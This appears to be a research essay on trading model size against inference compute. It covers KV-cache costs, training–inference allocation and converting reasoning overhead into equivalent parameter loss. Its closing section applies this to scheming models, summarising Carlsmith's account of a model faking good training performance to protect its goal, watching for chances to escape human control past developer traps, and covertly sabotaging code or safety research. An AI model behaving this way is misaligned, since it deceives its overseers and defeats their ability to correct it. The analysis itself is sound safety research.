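Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model has stored a fact and answers in 20 tokens, which takes 2.8 × 10¹² FLOPs. A 7-billion-parameter model that first processes 2,000 tokens of search results uses about 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The exchange rate for this tenfold cut in parameters is therefore 10, not counting the search itself. If the question also requires 1,000 tokens of reasoning from both models, the rate drops to 0.3, because the compute the small model saves on reasoning exceeds the compute it uses to process the search results.

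Retrieval works only for facts that someone has written down and that the model can access. The model must also identify what it is missing and recognise the passage that supplies it. This is easy for a founding date but harder when the solution depends on noticing a connection to a result the model has never encountered, because nothing prompts the model to search for that result. The facts still take up storage, but in a database instead of in parameters.

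Tools can also supply serial steps. A model that can run code can apply a hash function 10,000 times with a short program. An exchange rate measured without tools can therefore be far too high for a model that has them. The total should include the compute the tools use.

### The two walls

Without tools, both limits appear on the equal-performance curve. The first comes from stored facts. If a task depends on 10 billion bits of them, a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs at least 5 billion parameters. As the model shrinks toward that size, the compute needed to offset a further cut grows without limit, and σ falls to zero.

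The second limit is the minimum number of sequential passes. If a task takes 10,000 steps that can't be combined by a shortcut or within a single pass, extra parameters cannot shorten the chain of thought below 10,000 steps. A larger model then uses more FLOPs for the same result, because each pass takes more compute.

On a benchmark, the limit set by stored facts usually appears as a gradual drop in score as models get smaller, because the questions depend on facts of different obscurity. Suppose that half the questions test recall and half test reasoning. According to Li's trend, a model with a tenth of the parameters scores about 16 points lower on the recall half. It can still match the larger model's total if longer reasoning puts it 16 points ahead on the other half. The equal totals would give a finite exchange rate, but the two models would have quite different abilities.

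An exchange rate is therefore usable only when the smaller model has stored the facts it needs or can look them up, and both models can perform enough steps in sequence. It should be measured on tasks that depend on recall and reasoning in similar proportions to the task of interest.

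## How the choice of cost changes the rate

Most of the rates so far are in FLOPs, which are easy to calculate. But a chip often spends longer reading from memory than doing arithmetic, users care about waiting time, and companies care about money. A small model makes up for its size by writing more tokens, and FLOPs, memory traffic, waiting time and money each grow differently with the length of the text. For one pair of models below, the exchange rate is 0.86 in FLOPs and 8.1 in memory traffic on a busy server.

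### The key-value cache

In every layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers for each token, called the key and the value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and the value as the information to draw from it. The model stores both in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to generate the next one. According to *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (2025), this reading dominates the running time during generation.

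Smaller models do not have proportionally smaller caches. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model takes up 1.2 GB, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. The 32-billion-parameter model has 53 times as many parameters, yet its cache for the same text is only 8 GB. On average, doubling the parameters of a Qwen3 model enlarges the cache by 18%.

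A busy server processes many queries together. It reads the parameters once per step for the whole batch, but it reads a separate cache for each query. In large batches, each query's share of the parameter reads is therefore close to zero, while its cache reads stay the same.

Suppose that Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters reach the same score when the small one writes 24,000 tokens and the large one writes 8,000. The table gives the cost of one answer. The memory figures use the parameter and cache sizes listed in *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025).

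| Cost of one answer | 14 billion, 8,000 tokens | 4 billion, 24,000 tokens | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs, parameters only | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.86 |
| FLOPs, including attention | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 |
| Memory traffic, one query at a time | 225 TB | 219 TB | 0.97 |
| Memory traffic, 16 queries together | 19 TB | 51 TB | 2.7 |
| Memory traffic, very large batch | 4.9 TB | 40 TB | 8.1 |

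When a chip handles one query at a time, most of what it reads is parameters, and the two models cost almost the same. As the batch grows, the parameters' share of the reading shrinks, and the small model's longer text becomes the main cost.

### Extra parameters or extra tokens

Sadhukhan and colleagues combine arithmetic and memory traffic in one cost. For an answer of L tokens to a short question, it is approximately

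cost = 2NL + rSL² + I·SL²

The first term is the usual compute for N parameters. The second is the arithmetic of attention, where S is the number of values the cache stores per token and r is the number of attention heads that share each stored key and value. The third is the time spent reading the cache, converted to FLOPs. Each stored value takes two bytes and the text is on average half its final length L, so the chip reads about SL² bytes in total. I is the number of FLOPs the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. The formula leaves out the time spent reading the parameters because it assumes large batches.

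I is in the hundreds on current chips, so the third term soon outgrows the others. Sadhukhan and colleagues calculate that for answers of more than 4,096 tokens, the total for attention, including reading the cache, is 10 to 1,000 times the total for the parameter arithmetic.

When the cost is proportional to SL², a Qwen3 model with a tenth of the parameters can write only about 1.3 times as many tokens as a larger one for the same cost, compared with ten times as many if only 2NL counts. If the smaller model needs m times as many tokens to match the larger one, its cost rises with m² rather than m.

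Sadhukhan and colleagues applied this cost to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and to models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They tested the models on two sets of AIME competition problems and 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In one set of experiments, they varied the maximum length of the chain of thought, and in another, they varied the number of samples and measured pass@k.

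For Qwen3 models below about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was a better use of resources than generating more tokens or samples. For the distilled models, the threshold was 7 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models when given the same resources, even at accuracies below 40%, and only the two largest models benefited from chains longer than 10,000 tokens. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only FLOPs, each model size was the best choice for some range of budgets. Choosing by the fuller measure reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

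These thresholds depend on the hardware and the kind of attention. The costs come from the specifications of Nvidia's B200 chip and assume a cloud server with large batches. Sadhukhan and colleagues note that small models may be the better choice on a personal computer, where reading the parameters can make up most of the cost, as it does in the one-query row of the table.

Sparse attention, where each new token reads only a selected part of the cache, also favours small models. If each token reads at most B earlier tokens, total reading grows with B·L instead of L². In tests with ideal token selection, sparse attention raised the share of problems solved by 50 to 60 percentage points at low budgets and by about 5 at high ones, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters became competitive again. A practical version that selects whole blocks of tokens matched the accuracy of full attention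 with 8.6 times fewer resources. Newer models such as DeepSeek's V4 use much less compute for long texts than their predecessors, so the thresholds from 2025 may be too high for them.

Memory capacity can also be the limit, as on a single graphics card. Kim and colleagues tested about 1,700 combinations of model size, numerical precision, answer length and number of samples. For models smaller than about 4.2 GB, the size of a 4-billion-parameter model with 8 bits per parameter, extra memory was better used for more parameters than for a longer cache. For example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 6,000 tokens beat a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 18,000 on AIME problems, although both used about 2.6 GB including the cache. Above 4.2 GB, extra memory was better used for longer answers until accuracy levelled off.

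### Delay and money

A model generates tokens one after another, so delay depends mainly on the length of the answer. Kim and colleagues measured 137.7 seconds for 6,000 tokens from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 at full precision, and 130.1 seconds for 10,000 tokens from a version compressed to a third of the size. The compressed model was only 1.8 times faster per token. If switching to the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same speed-up, generating three times as many tokens with it would take 1.7 times as long.

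Running a large model on more chips can make it faster, but it raises the cost per token. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured delay and cost per token for reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the MATH-500 problems. Accuracy rose with time at first and then levelled off. Spreading a 14-billion-parameter model over four chips made it only 1.7 times faster on average, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Doing the same with the 1.5-billion-parameter models made them slower.

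In the example of the two Qwen3 models, a similar speed-up for the larger one would raise the exchange rate in delay from 1.7 to 2.9. But renting four chips for 1/1.7 of the time costs 2.4 times as much as renting one for the full time, so the exchange rate in money would fall to 0.72. The small model would be cheaper but much slower. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine measurements on different chips.

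Providers of any model must choose between faster generation and a lower cost per token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the fastest generation speed possible at each cost per token by varying the batch size and the way the work is divided among chips. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that models with the same number of parameters can differ in delay by a factor of up to 3.5 because of their network design.

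A model that uses less compute per token can use more compute per answer. On the reasoning problems of *OckBench* (2025), a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters generated 116,200 tokens on average and got 21.5% right. A model from the same family with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, generated 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. At 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of active parameters, the smaller model used 2.3 times as much compute.

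### Dividing compute between training and use

Over a model's lifetime, the cost also includes its training. In 2023, before reasoning models appeared, Villalobos and Atkinson surveyed ways to exchange training compute for inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists the largest exchanges they considered possible, given here as factors:

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
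|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40 | 40 |
| Pruning (removing parameters) | 10 | 10 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checks | 10 | 28 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. When answers are easy to check, much more compute can be traded, but at a worse rate. Their survey gives no estimate for chains of thought.

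Epoch AI used such rates to work out how a developer should divide its compute. Let T be the training compute and I now stand for the total inference compute over the model's lifetime. Suppose that β orders of magnitude more training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute at equal performance. For a very small step, training compute then grows by a fraction βε and inference compute shrinks by a fraction αε, so the total changes by

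βεT − αεI

If this is negative, more training saves compute overall, and if it is positive, less training does. The total is lowest when βT = αI, which gives

T / (T + I) = α / (α + β)

Suppose a developer plans to use 10 units of compute for training and 290 for inference, and a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a hundredfold increase in inference compute. With β = 1 and α = 2, total compute is lowest when training takes two thirds of it. The developer can reach this split at equal performance by increasing training compute 3.9-fold, to 38.7 units, and cutting inference compute 15-fold, to 19.3. The total falls from 300 units to 58.

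The saving is much smaller when the plan is already fairly balanced. Starting from 150 units each, the best split reduces the total only from 300 to 283. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to use roughly similar amounts of compute for training and inference, even if the true rate is uncertain. At the rate for Hex, where ten times more training replaces 15 times more search, the best split gives training 54% of the total. At the rough estimate of 0.66 orders of magnitude from Ruiloba Portilla's data for GPQA Diamond, it gives training 40%.

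The rule works only while the exchange remains possible. A developer that has already used every method of saving inference compute may still spend most of its budget on inference. The rule also assumes that the developer can predict demand and that a FLOP costs the same in training and inference.

### Training longer or stopping early

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, applied the same idea to model size. For a target loss and an expected number of tokens D_inf over the model's lifetime, they looked for the combination of parameters N and training tokens D that minimises

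6ND + 2N·D_inf

A developer planning to train a 13-billion-parameter model that will process an expected 2 trillion tokens in use could save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead. The Train-to-Test law of Roberts and colleagues extends this kind of calculation to models that draw several samples per question.

Sardana and colleagues also calculated the cost in money. Training typically uses about half of a chip's arithmetic capacity, while generation can use as little as 1%, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. At those rates, a FLOP takes 50 times as much chip time in generation as in training. A 70-billion-parameter model sized by the Chinchilla rule that processes 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more FLOPs than the choice that minimizes FLOPs, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest choice.

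The 1% figure makes small models look especially attractive. *Inference economics of language models* assumes 15% in a worked example, which would reduce the factor of 50 to about 3. The factor largely cancels in an exchange rate between two models that are both in use, because it raises the cost of both, but it matters when inference is weighed against training.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to check whether small models keep learning from so much extra text. The models' loss kept falling as the amount of text grew, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model. But it fell more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary training runs predicts, so the real savings are probably smaller than the calculated ones.

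If a model will answer few questions, training it less and using more compute on each answer can reduce total compute. *FLOP-Efficient Training*, published in January 2026, describes a method for deciding when to stop training. The method predicts the model's final accuracy from its scores so far. It also tests the current model with a few samples per question and estimates how many samples the model would need to reach that accuracy. Training stops when a saved version of the model can match the predicted accuracy with a number of samples that fits the compute budget.

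The 92% saving mentioned earlier was for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on HumanEval's programming problems. With eight samples per problem, an early version of the model matched a single answer from the fully trained one. Subtracting the compute used for sampling during training reduces the saving to 85.5%.

Whether this pays off depends on how much people use the model. Let r be the fraction of the full training compute that remains, and λ the factor by which inference becomes more expensive. The shorter training is worthwhile as long as the training saved exceeds the extra inference:

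(1 − r) · 6ND ≥ (λ − 1) · 2N·D_inf

Solving for D_inf, the number of tokens the fully trained model would have processed in use, gives

D_inf ≤ 3D(1 − r) / (λ − 1)

The study uses 6 instead of 3 because it assumes a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. The usual formulas, 6N per training token and 2N per inference token, give a ratio of three, which halves the limit.

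For TinyLlama's 92% saving and eight samples, the limit is about 0.4D, so the shorter training saves compute only until the model has processed about 40% as many tokens as the full training run would have used. The study's most optimistic figure, 70 billion answers before the saving is used up, assumes that inference takes only 20% more compute, which is far too little for eight samples. The TinyLlama result is also a pass@8 score, which assumes a reliable way to identify a correct answer. With a learned verifier and 16 samples, a maths model trained on 10 billion extra tokens still scored 19.4%, compared with 15.1% for a single answer from one trained on 50 billion.

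### Which cost matters for a reasoning overhead

Reasoning overhead lowers performance only if it uses a resource the model needs for its task. The exchange rate should therefore be measured in whichever resource is capped while the model works. The total resources used in training are irrelevant here because training is already over.

When tokens are limited, each token of overhead leaves one fewer for the task. A model that can write 16,000 tokens and uses 1,600 of them on overhead has 10% fewer for the task. If memory traffic is the limit instead, the same overhead uses a larger share of the budget. Making a long text 10% longer raises the arithmetic for the parameters by 10% but cache reading by 21%, because later tokens must also read the extra ones.

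With a limit on money, the effect depends on the kind of task. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of reasoning runs, so 10% more reasoning would raise the cost by more than 9%. Coding agents spend much of their budget on rereading. At the list prices for Moonshot's Kimi K3, an output token costs about 50 times as much as a token the agent rereads from the cache. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, at those prices and at low effort, output made up 3.6% of an agent's tokens and 53.6% of its costs. Writing 10% more would therefore raise the cost by about 5%, plus a little for rereading the extra text at each later step.

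If time is limited, the speed of the tools also matters. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models play text adventure games within fixed time limits. When the games responded immediately, the 8-billion-parameter model could make more moves than the 14- and 32-billion ones, which let it outscore them in one of the four games at limits of 50 to 120 seconds. When each response took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves and the largest scored highest in every game.

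Slow tools make an overhead less harmful in the same way. Suppose an agent reasons for 10 seconds before each action and then waits 50 seconds for the result. Reasoning for 10% longer adds one second to a 60-second step, or 1.7%. If the result came instantly, it would add 10%.

If none of these resources is capped, the model can use as much extra compute as it needs to do the task equally well. The overhead costs the operator money, but performance doesn't fall, so there is no loss to express as an equivalent reduction in model size.

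## Turning a reasoning overhead into an equivalent loss of model size

When a model with a limited number of tokens uses some of them on something other than its task, it performs as if it had fewer tokens. An exchange rate converts this loss into parameters by giving the size of the smaller model that would perform equally well if it used all the tokens for the task. At the rates measured for reasoning models, tree search, and looped or parallel networks, using 1% of the tokens on overhead is equivalent to making the model 0.2% to 0.4% smaller. The equivalent reduction in size is close to zero on tasks that don't benefit from longer reasoning, and it can exceed 1% when the model makes many attempts and a perfect check picks out the correct one.

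### Deriving the conversion

Let score(N, C) be the performance of a model with N parameters and a maximum inference-time compute of C. If an overhead takes a share f of the budget, (1 − f)C remains for the task. The equivalent size N′ is the solution of

score(N′, C) = score(N, (1 − f)C)

If the elasticity σ is constant, a model r times smaller needs r^(1/σ) times the compute, so all models with the same value of N · C^σ perform equally well. Setting this value equal for the two models gives

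N′ · C^σ = N · ((1 − f)C)^σ

The budget C cancels out, which leaves

N′/N = (1 − f)^σ

For small f, the right-hand side is close to 1 − σf, so the overhead is equivalent to shrinking the model by a fraction of about σf. This approximation holds even if σ varies along the curve, because the effect of a small overhead depends only on the slope at the model's current size and budget.

The 8-billion-parameter model in the invented test at the start uses 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs to write 1,000 tokens. Its elasticity towards the 4-billion-parameter model is 0.5. With a 1% overhead, N′/N is 0.99^0.5, or about 0.995, which is equivalent to losing about 0.5% of the parameters, or 40 million.

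### A limit on tokens instead of FLOPs

The equivalent model in this example has 7.96 billion parameters. It uses slightly less compute per token, so it can write 1,005 tokens with the same number of FLOPs. If the limit were 1,000 tokens rather than a fixed number of FLOPs, the smaller model could not make up for its size by writing more. Each lost parameter would then reduce performance more, so the same overhead would be equivalent to a smaller loss of size.

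The elasticity for a token limit follows from C = 2NT, where T is the number of tokens. If N · C^σ is constant, so is N^(1+σ) · T^σ, and therefore

σ_T = σ / (1 + σ)

The formula for the equivalent loss of parameters stays the same, with σ_T in place of σ. In the example, σ_T is 1/3, so the 1% overhead is equivalent to losing 0.33% of the parameters, or 27 million.

A token limit is often more realistic than a FLOP limit, because developers commonly limit the length of a model's output. A FLOP limit can also leave the equation without a useful solution. In some sampling experiments, a smaller model does better than a larger one at equal compute, so no smaller model performs worse with the same FLOPs. When the number of tokens or samples is fixed instead, the smaller model usually does worse, so the conversion still works.

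### Other deficits expressed as size or compute

Researchers already use equivalent size to compare very different kinds of model. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, did this for mixtures of experts. They trained 168 models and fitted a law for the loss L(N, E), where N is the number of parameters that process each token and E is the number of experts. They then solved

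L(N̄, 1) = L(N, E)

for N̄, the size of an ordinary model with the same loss, and called it the effective parameter count. This is the same step as solving for N′ above, except that N̄ expresses a gain.

The gain from adding experts shrinks as the network grows. With 128 experts, a network that uses 5 million parameters per token matches an ordinary model with 55 million, 11 times as many. By the same formula, a network that uses a billion parameters per token would match an ordinary model only about four times larger. Clark and colleagues note that their numbers are valid only for models trained on 130 billion tokens.

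Other studies use effective parameter counts for losses. Quantization stores the numbers in a network with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes them less precise. In Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, the authors trained 465 models at different levels of precision and fitted

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−b/γ))

where b is the number of bits per parameter and γ measures how sensitive the model is to low precision. They found that a smaller model with more bits per parameter can have the same loss as a larger one with fewer.

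Researchers disagree about the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports significant deviations from it for floating-point formats, and Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) found in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* that it fits poorly at higher precision. But these disagreements are about how precision affects N_eff, and researchers still use the concept. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), for example, converts precision into an effective parameter count.

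Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, give the multipliers directly. They compared models trained with compressed parameters to ordinary ones, which store each parameter in 16 bits:

| Compression during training | Effective parameters per actual parameter | Equivalent loss of size |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit parameters | 0.923 | 7.7% |
| Half of the parameters set to zero | 0.871 | 12.9% |
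| 2-bit parameters | 0.702 | 29.8% |
| 1-bit parameters | 0.466 | 53.4% |

When Frantar and colleagues doubled the amount of training data for two of their settings, the multipliers still predicted the loss almost exactly.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), used equivalent training compute in a similar way. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for studying the inside of a language model. It approximates the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal state with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. This raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

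Gao and colleagues preferred this measure because the autoencoder looked almost perfect on the usual one, scoring 98.2%. The usual measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the internal state to zero, which is so large that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the best model size grows as the square root of training compute, a tenfold reduction in compute corresponds to a model with about a third of the parameters, trained on about a third of the data.

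Two findings from this work apply to reasoning overheads. First, separate deficits usually multiply. Kumar and colleagues found this for low precision in different parts of a network, and Panferov and colleagues for combinations of low precision and parameters set to zero. If an overhead also occupied a share p of the parameters, for example with knowledge that is useless for the task, the natural first estimate would be

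N′/N = (1 − p) · (1 − f)^σ

With p at 2%, f at 1% and an elasticity of 0.43, the total loss is 2.4%.

Second, the effect of a deficit depends on whether it is present during training. Kumar and colleagues found that when they reduced precision only after training, the damage grew with the amount of training data, so no constant multiplier could describe it. A model that has an overhead throughout training may learn to work around it, for example by shortening its other reasoning. If the overhead first appears after training, the model can't have learned to do this, and the loss could be larger than the conversion predicts.

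### Elasticities from the measured rates

The elasticities and losses below are calculations from published rates, not direct measurements of an overhead.

The law for parallel streams from Chen and colleagues at Alibaba multiplies the effective parameter count by 1 + k · ln P, where P is the number of streams. Reducing the number of streams by 1% therefore lowers the effective count by k / (1 + k · ln P) percent. For code, k is 0.39, so the loss at eight streams is 0.39/1.81, or 0.22%. For general text, the loss at eight streams is 0.20%. The loss is larger with fewer streams, reaching 0.39% for code when there is only one.

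In the looped model of Schwethelm and colleagues, a token passes through four layers once and another four layers four times. At φ = 0.46, the repeated layers are equivalent to 7.6 ordinary ones, which brings the model's total to 11.6. Repeating the block 1% fewer times would lower this total by 0.46 × 7.6/11.6, or 0.30%, and lower compute by 0.8%, because 16 of the 20 layer passes are in the repeated block. The elasticity of equivalent layers with respect to compute is therefore 0.30/0.8, or 0.38.

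This figure depends heavily on how researchers build and model the loops. It would be 0.30 with the φ for truncated backpropagation and 0.58 with the φ for hyperconnections. The two bounded laws imply lower values at four loops, 0.22 for Xiong and colleagues' law and 0.07 for Meta's law for dense models.

Jones's rate for Hex is an elasticity of 0.85 for training compute. Multiplying it by the exponent of 0.62 or 0.63 that Neumann and Gros found for the best network size in two other games gives 0.53 for parameters. Jones measured search in compute, so 0.53 applies to a limit on FLOPs. For a limit on the number of positions the network evaluates, σ_T is 0.53/1.53, or 0.35.

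For reasoning models, Ruiloba Portilla found that models with a tenth of the training compute needed 14.4 times as many tokens on GPQA Diamond. This gives an elasticity of log 10 / log 14.4, or 0.86, for training compute, which the square-root rule halves to 0.43 for parameters. Because the overhead is measured in tokens, 0.43 is already σ_T, and the figure for a FLOP limit is 0.76.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking that imply a σ_T of 0.19 to 0.25, about half this figure.

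| Mechanism | Smaller model's training | σ_T (limit on tokens or passes) | σ (limit on FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight parallel streams, code | same data | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Four loops, φ = 0.46 | same data | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Tree search in Hex | reduced | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning models on GPQA Diamond | reduced | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking | reduced | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0.24 to 0.33 |

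For streams and loops, the limit in the third column applies to the number of times the model runs its layers. The next table uses that column to convert four sizes of overhead into equivalent losses of parameters:

| Overhead | Parallel streams | Loops | Tree search in Hex | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
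| 50% | 14% | 23% | 21% | 26% |

With a limit on FLOPs, a reasoning overhead of 1% would be equivalent to losing 0.28% to 0.76% of model size, and an overhead of 50% would be equivalent to losing 17% to 41%.

In a 70-billion-parameter model, the 0.43% in the last column is about 300 million parameters. For comparison, training with 4-bit parameters is equivalent to losing 7.7% of the model's size. To cause the same loss, an overhead would have to take up 17% of the tokens at the rate for reasoning models, or 31% at the rate for parallel streams. To match the loss from OpenAI's autoencoder, it would have to take up 93% of the tokens at the rate for reasoning models.

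The rate for reasoning models is the most relevant to chain-of-thought overhead, but it is also one of the least certain. Each group of models spans a range of training compute, so σ_T could be between 0.22 and 0.65. The figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude in Ruiloba Portilla's text would give 0.36.

In the rows marked "reduced", the equivalent model has both fewer parameters and less training data. At the Chinchilla optimum, cutting the data by 1% hurts about as much as cutting the parameters by 1%. An overhead equivalent to cutting both by 0.43% is therefore equivalent to cutting parameters alone by about 0.86%.

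Repeated sampling with a perfect check gives a much higher elasticity. The Pythia models were trained on the same data, and the 1-billion-parameter model needed 5.7 times as many samples as the 12-billion one to solve half of the MATH problems. This gives an elasticity of log 12 / log 5.7, or 1.4, so 1% fewer samples is equivalent to losing 1.4% of the parameters. The equivalent loss of size can therefore be larger than the overhead, at least for these weak models with a perfect check.

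### A fixed number of tokens or a fixed share

The effect of an overhead depends on how it grows with the length of the task. Suppose that a model uses 200 tokens to consider something unrelated to its task and then works normally. At the rate for reasoning models, the loss depends on the token limit as follows:

| Token limit | Share taken by 200 tokens | Equivalent loss of size | Loss in a 70-billion-parameter model |
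|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 4.4% | 3.1 billion |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.43% | 300 million |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 30 million |

For an overhead of h tokens and a limit of T tokens, the loss is about σ_T · h/T, so raising the limit tenfold reduces the loss to a tenth if σ_T stays the same. The loss may shrink faster, because extra tokens usually become less valuable as the limit grows, which lowers σ_T.

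If the overhead recurs throughout the task, a larger budget doesn't reduce its share. An agent that writes 20 irrelevant tokens in every 1,000-token step has an overhead of 2% whether it runs for ten steps or a thousand. A model can also have both a one-time and a recurring overhead. If it has a budget of *T* tokens and uses 200 at the start and a fraction *a* of the budget afterwards, the total share is about *a* + 200/*T*. When *T* is 200,000 and *a* is 1%, the total is 1.1%, almost all of it from the recurring overhead.

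Averaging the overhead across different tasks can be misleading when token limits are fixed. Suppose half of a model's tasks have a limit of 2,000 tokens, the other half have a limit of 200,000, and each task has 200 tokens of overhead. The overhead takes up only 0.2% of the total tokens. But if every task counts equally towards the score, the relevant average is the mean of 10% and 0.1%, or about 5%, and almost all of that loss comes from the tasks with the shorter limit.

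### When the conversion fails

The conversion assumes that the model reaches its token limit. If a model has 8,000 tokens available and finishes a question in 5,000, an overhead of 80 tokens doesn't displace any useful reasoning. If the model reaches the limit on only one question in twenty, the overhead lowers performance only on those questions.

A training penalty on length can act like a limit. With a penalty of λ per token, as in the training of Inkling, the best place to stop is where one more token would add only λ to the probability of success. If the model had a hard limit at this length, an overhead of h tokens would lower its probability of success by about λh. With the penalty, it can instead write h more tokens and lose λh in reward. For a small overhead, the loss in reward is about the same either way, so the conversion still applies to a model in training even without a hard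 limit.

The formula also assumes that the overhead displaces computation of the same kind and value as the computation used to measure the rate. It uses the value of the last tokens in the budget, which is appropriate if the model makes room for the overhead by leaving out its least useful reasoning. An overhead that interrupts an important step, or distracts the model for the rest of the task, does more harm than the formula predicts. If part of the overhead helps with the task, the harm is smaller, and only the useless part should count towards f.

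Overhead inside a forward pass is a separate problem. Unrelated work might barely affect performance if it uses parts of a layer that the task leaves idle, but it could reduce performance substantially if it takes up layers that the task needs in sequence. The rates for streams and loops are the closest available guide to this kind of overhead. But they compare models trained with different numbers of streams or loops, and Schwethelm and colleagues treat the number of loops as part of a model's design rather than something a user can adjust.

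The conversion also depends on where the model is on its curve of performance against compute. Where the curve is flat, as at both ends of the range of search depths in Hex, σ is close to zero and even a large overhead has almost no effect on the score. In most half-year periods in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the runs with the most tokens did not have the highest scores, so some models were past the point where more tokens help.

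Some kinds of task have curves that are flat throughout, such as the benchmarks on which reasoning models brought no improvement. Epoch AI also cites OpenAI's report that an early version of o1 was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. For such tasks, a 10% overhead might be equivalent to no loss of model size. A single σ for a model is therefore an average over its tasks, and an overhead does the most harm on tasks that benefit most from longer reasoning.

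Finally, most of the rates come from comparisons over large factors, such as 10 times the training compute or 14 times the tokens, while the overhead may be only 1%. If the curve bends, its average slope can differ from the slope at any one point. Under the law for parallel streams, for example, the average elasticity for code between one and eight streams is log 1.81 / log 8, or 0.29, but the local value falls from 0.39 to 0.22. Using the average for a model with eight streams would therefore overstate the loss by about a third.

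Using the local value for a large overhead causes the opposite error. According to the law, going from eight streams to four is equivalent to losing 15% of the parameters. The table above gives 14% because it is calculated with a constant elasticity of 0.22. The difference would be larger for a curve that bends more sharply.

Testing the conversion directly at 1% would be very difficult. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, removing 0.43% of the parameters from a 70-billion-parameter model raises its loss by about 0.0001. The law of Schwethelm and colleagues fits their data well, yet its typical error is 0.010, about 80 times that increase. A more practical test would give a model a much larger overhead, such as 20% or 50% of its token limit, and compare its score with those of slightly smaller models from the same family. Repeating this with several overheads would show whether the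 equivalent loss of model size shrinks in proportion to the overhead, as the formula predicts.

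## Is scheming expensive? Applying the conversion

A scheming model has to do some reasoning that other models can skip, which could put it at a disadvantage in training. In the best-known estimate, this reasoning takes up 0.1% of the model's compute. Under most of the measured exchange rates, losing that much compute reduces a trillion-parameter model's performance as much as removing 200 to 500 million parameters, which is far more parameters than the model would save by having a simpler goal. But both effects may be too small to influence training.

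### Speed against simplicity

The estimate comes from Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). The report puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are somewhat above human level, understand their situation and come out of standard training methods. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of extra reasoning:

- **Deciding to perform well.** The model works backwards from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should score well in training, for example because training might otherwise change that goal.
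- **Checking for opportunities.** It has to judge whether it could now escape human control and succeed, even though developers may set traps that look like opportunities.
- **Acting covertly.** It may also put hidden flaws into code or do deliberately poor work on safety research, and must then keep its cover story consistent. A schemer can choose not to do any of this.

Carlsmith thinks the decision to scheme is probably easy. Checking whether it is safe to act is harder under close supervision, just as it would be hard to find a safe moment for a crime in a country where the police constantly set traps. Acting covertly takes the most effort.

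The simplicity argument, by contrast, favors scheming. A model that performs well because it wants to do the task, or wants the reward, needs one of a few particular goals. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training may find one that takes fewer parameters to represent, which would free parameters for other uses.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision to perform well takes ten steps, and the model finishes them before starting its task, the decision uses about 0.1% of the compute that could have gone to the task. Carlsmith heard this kind of argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

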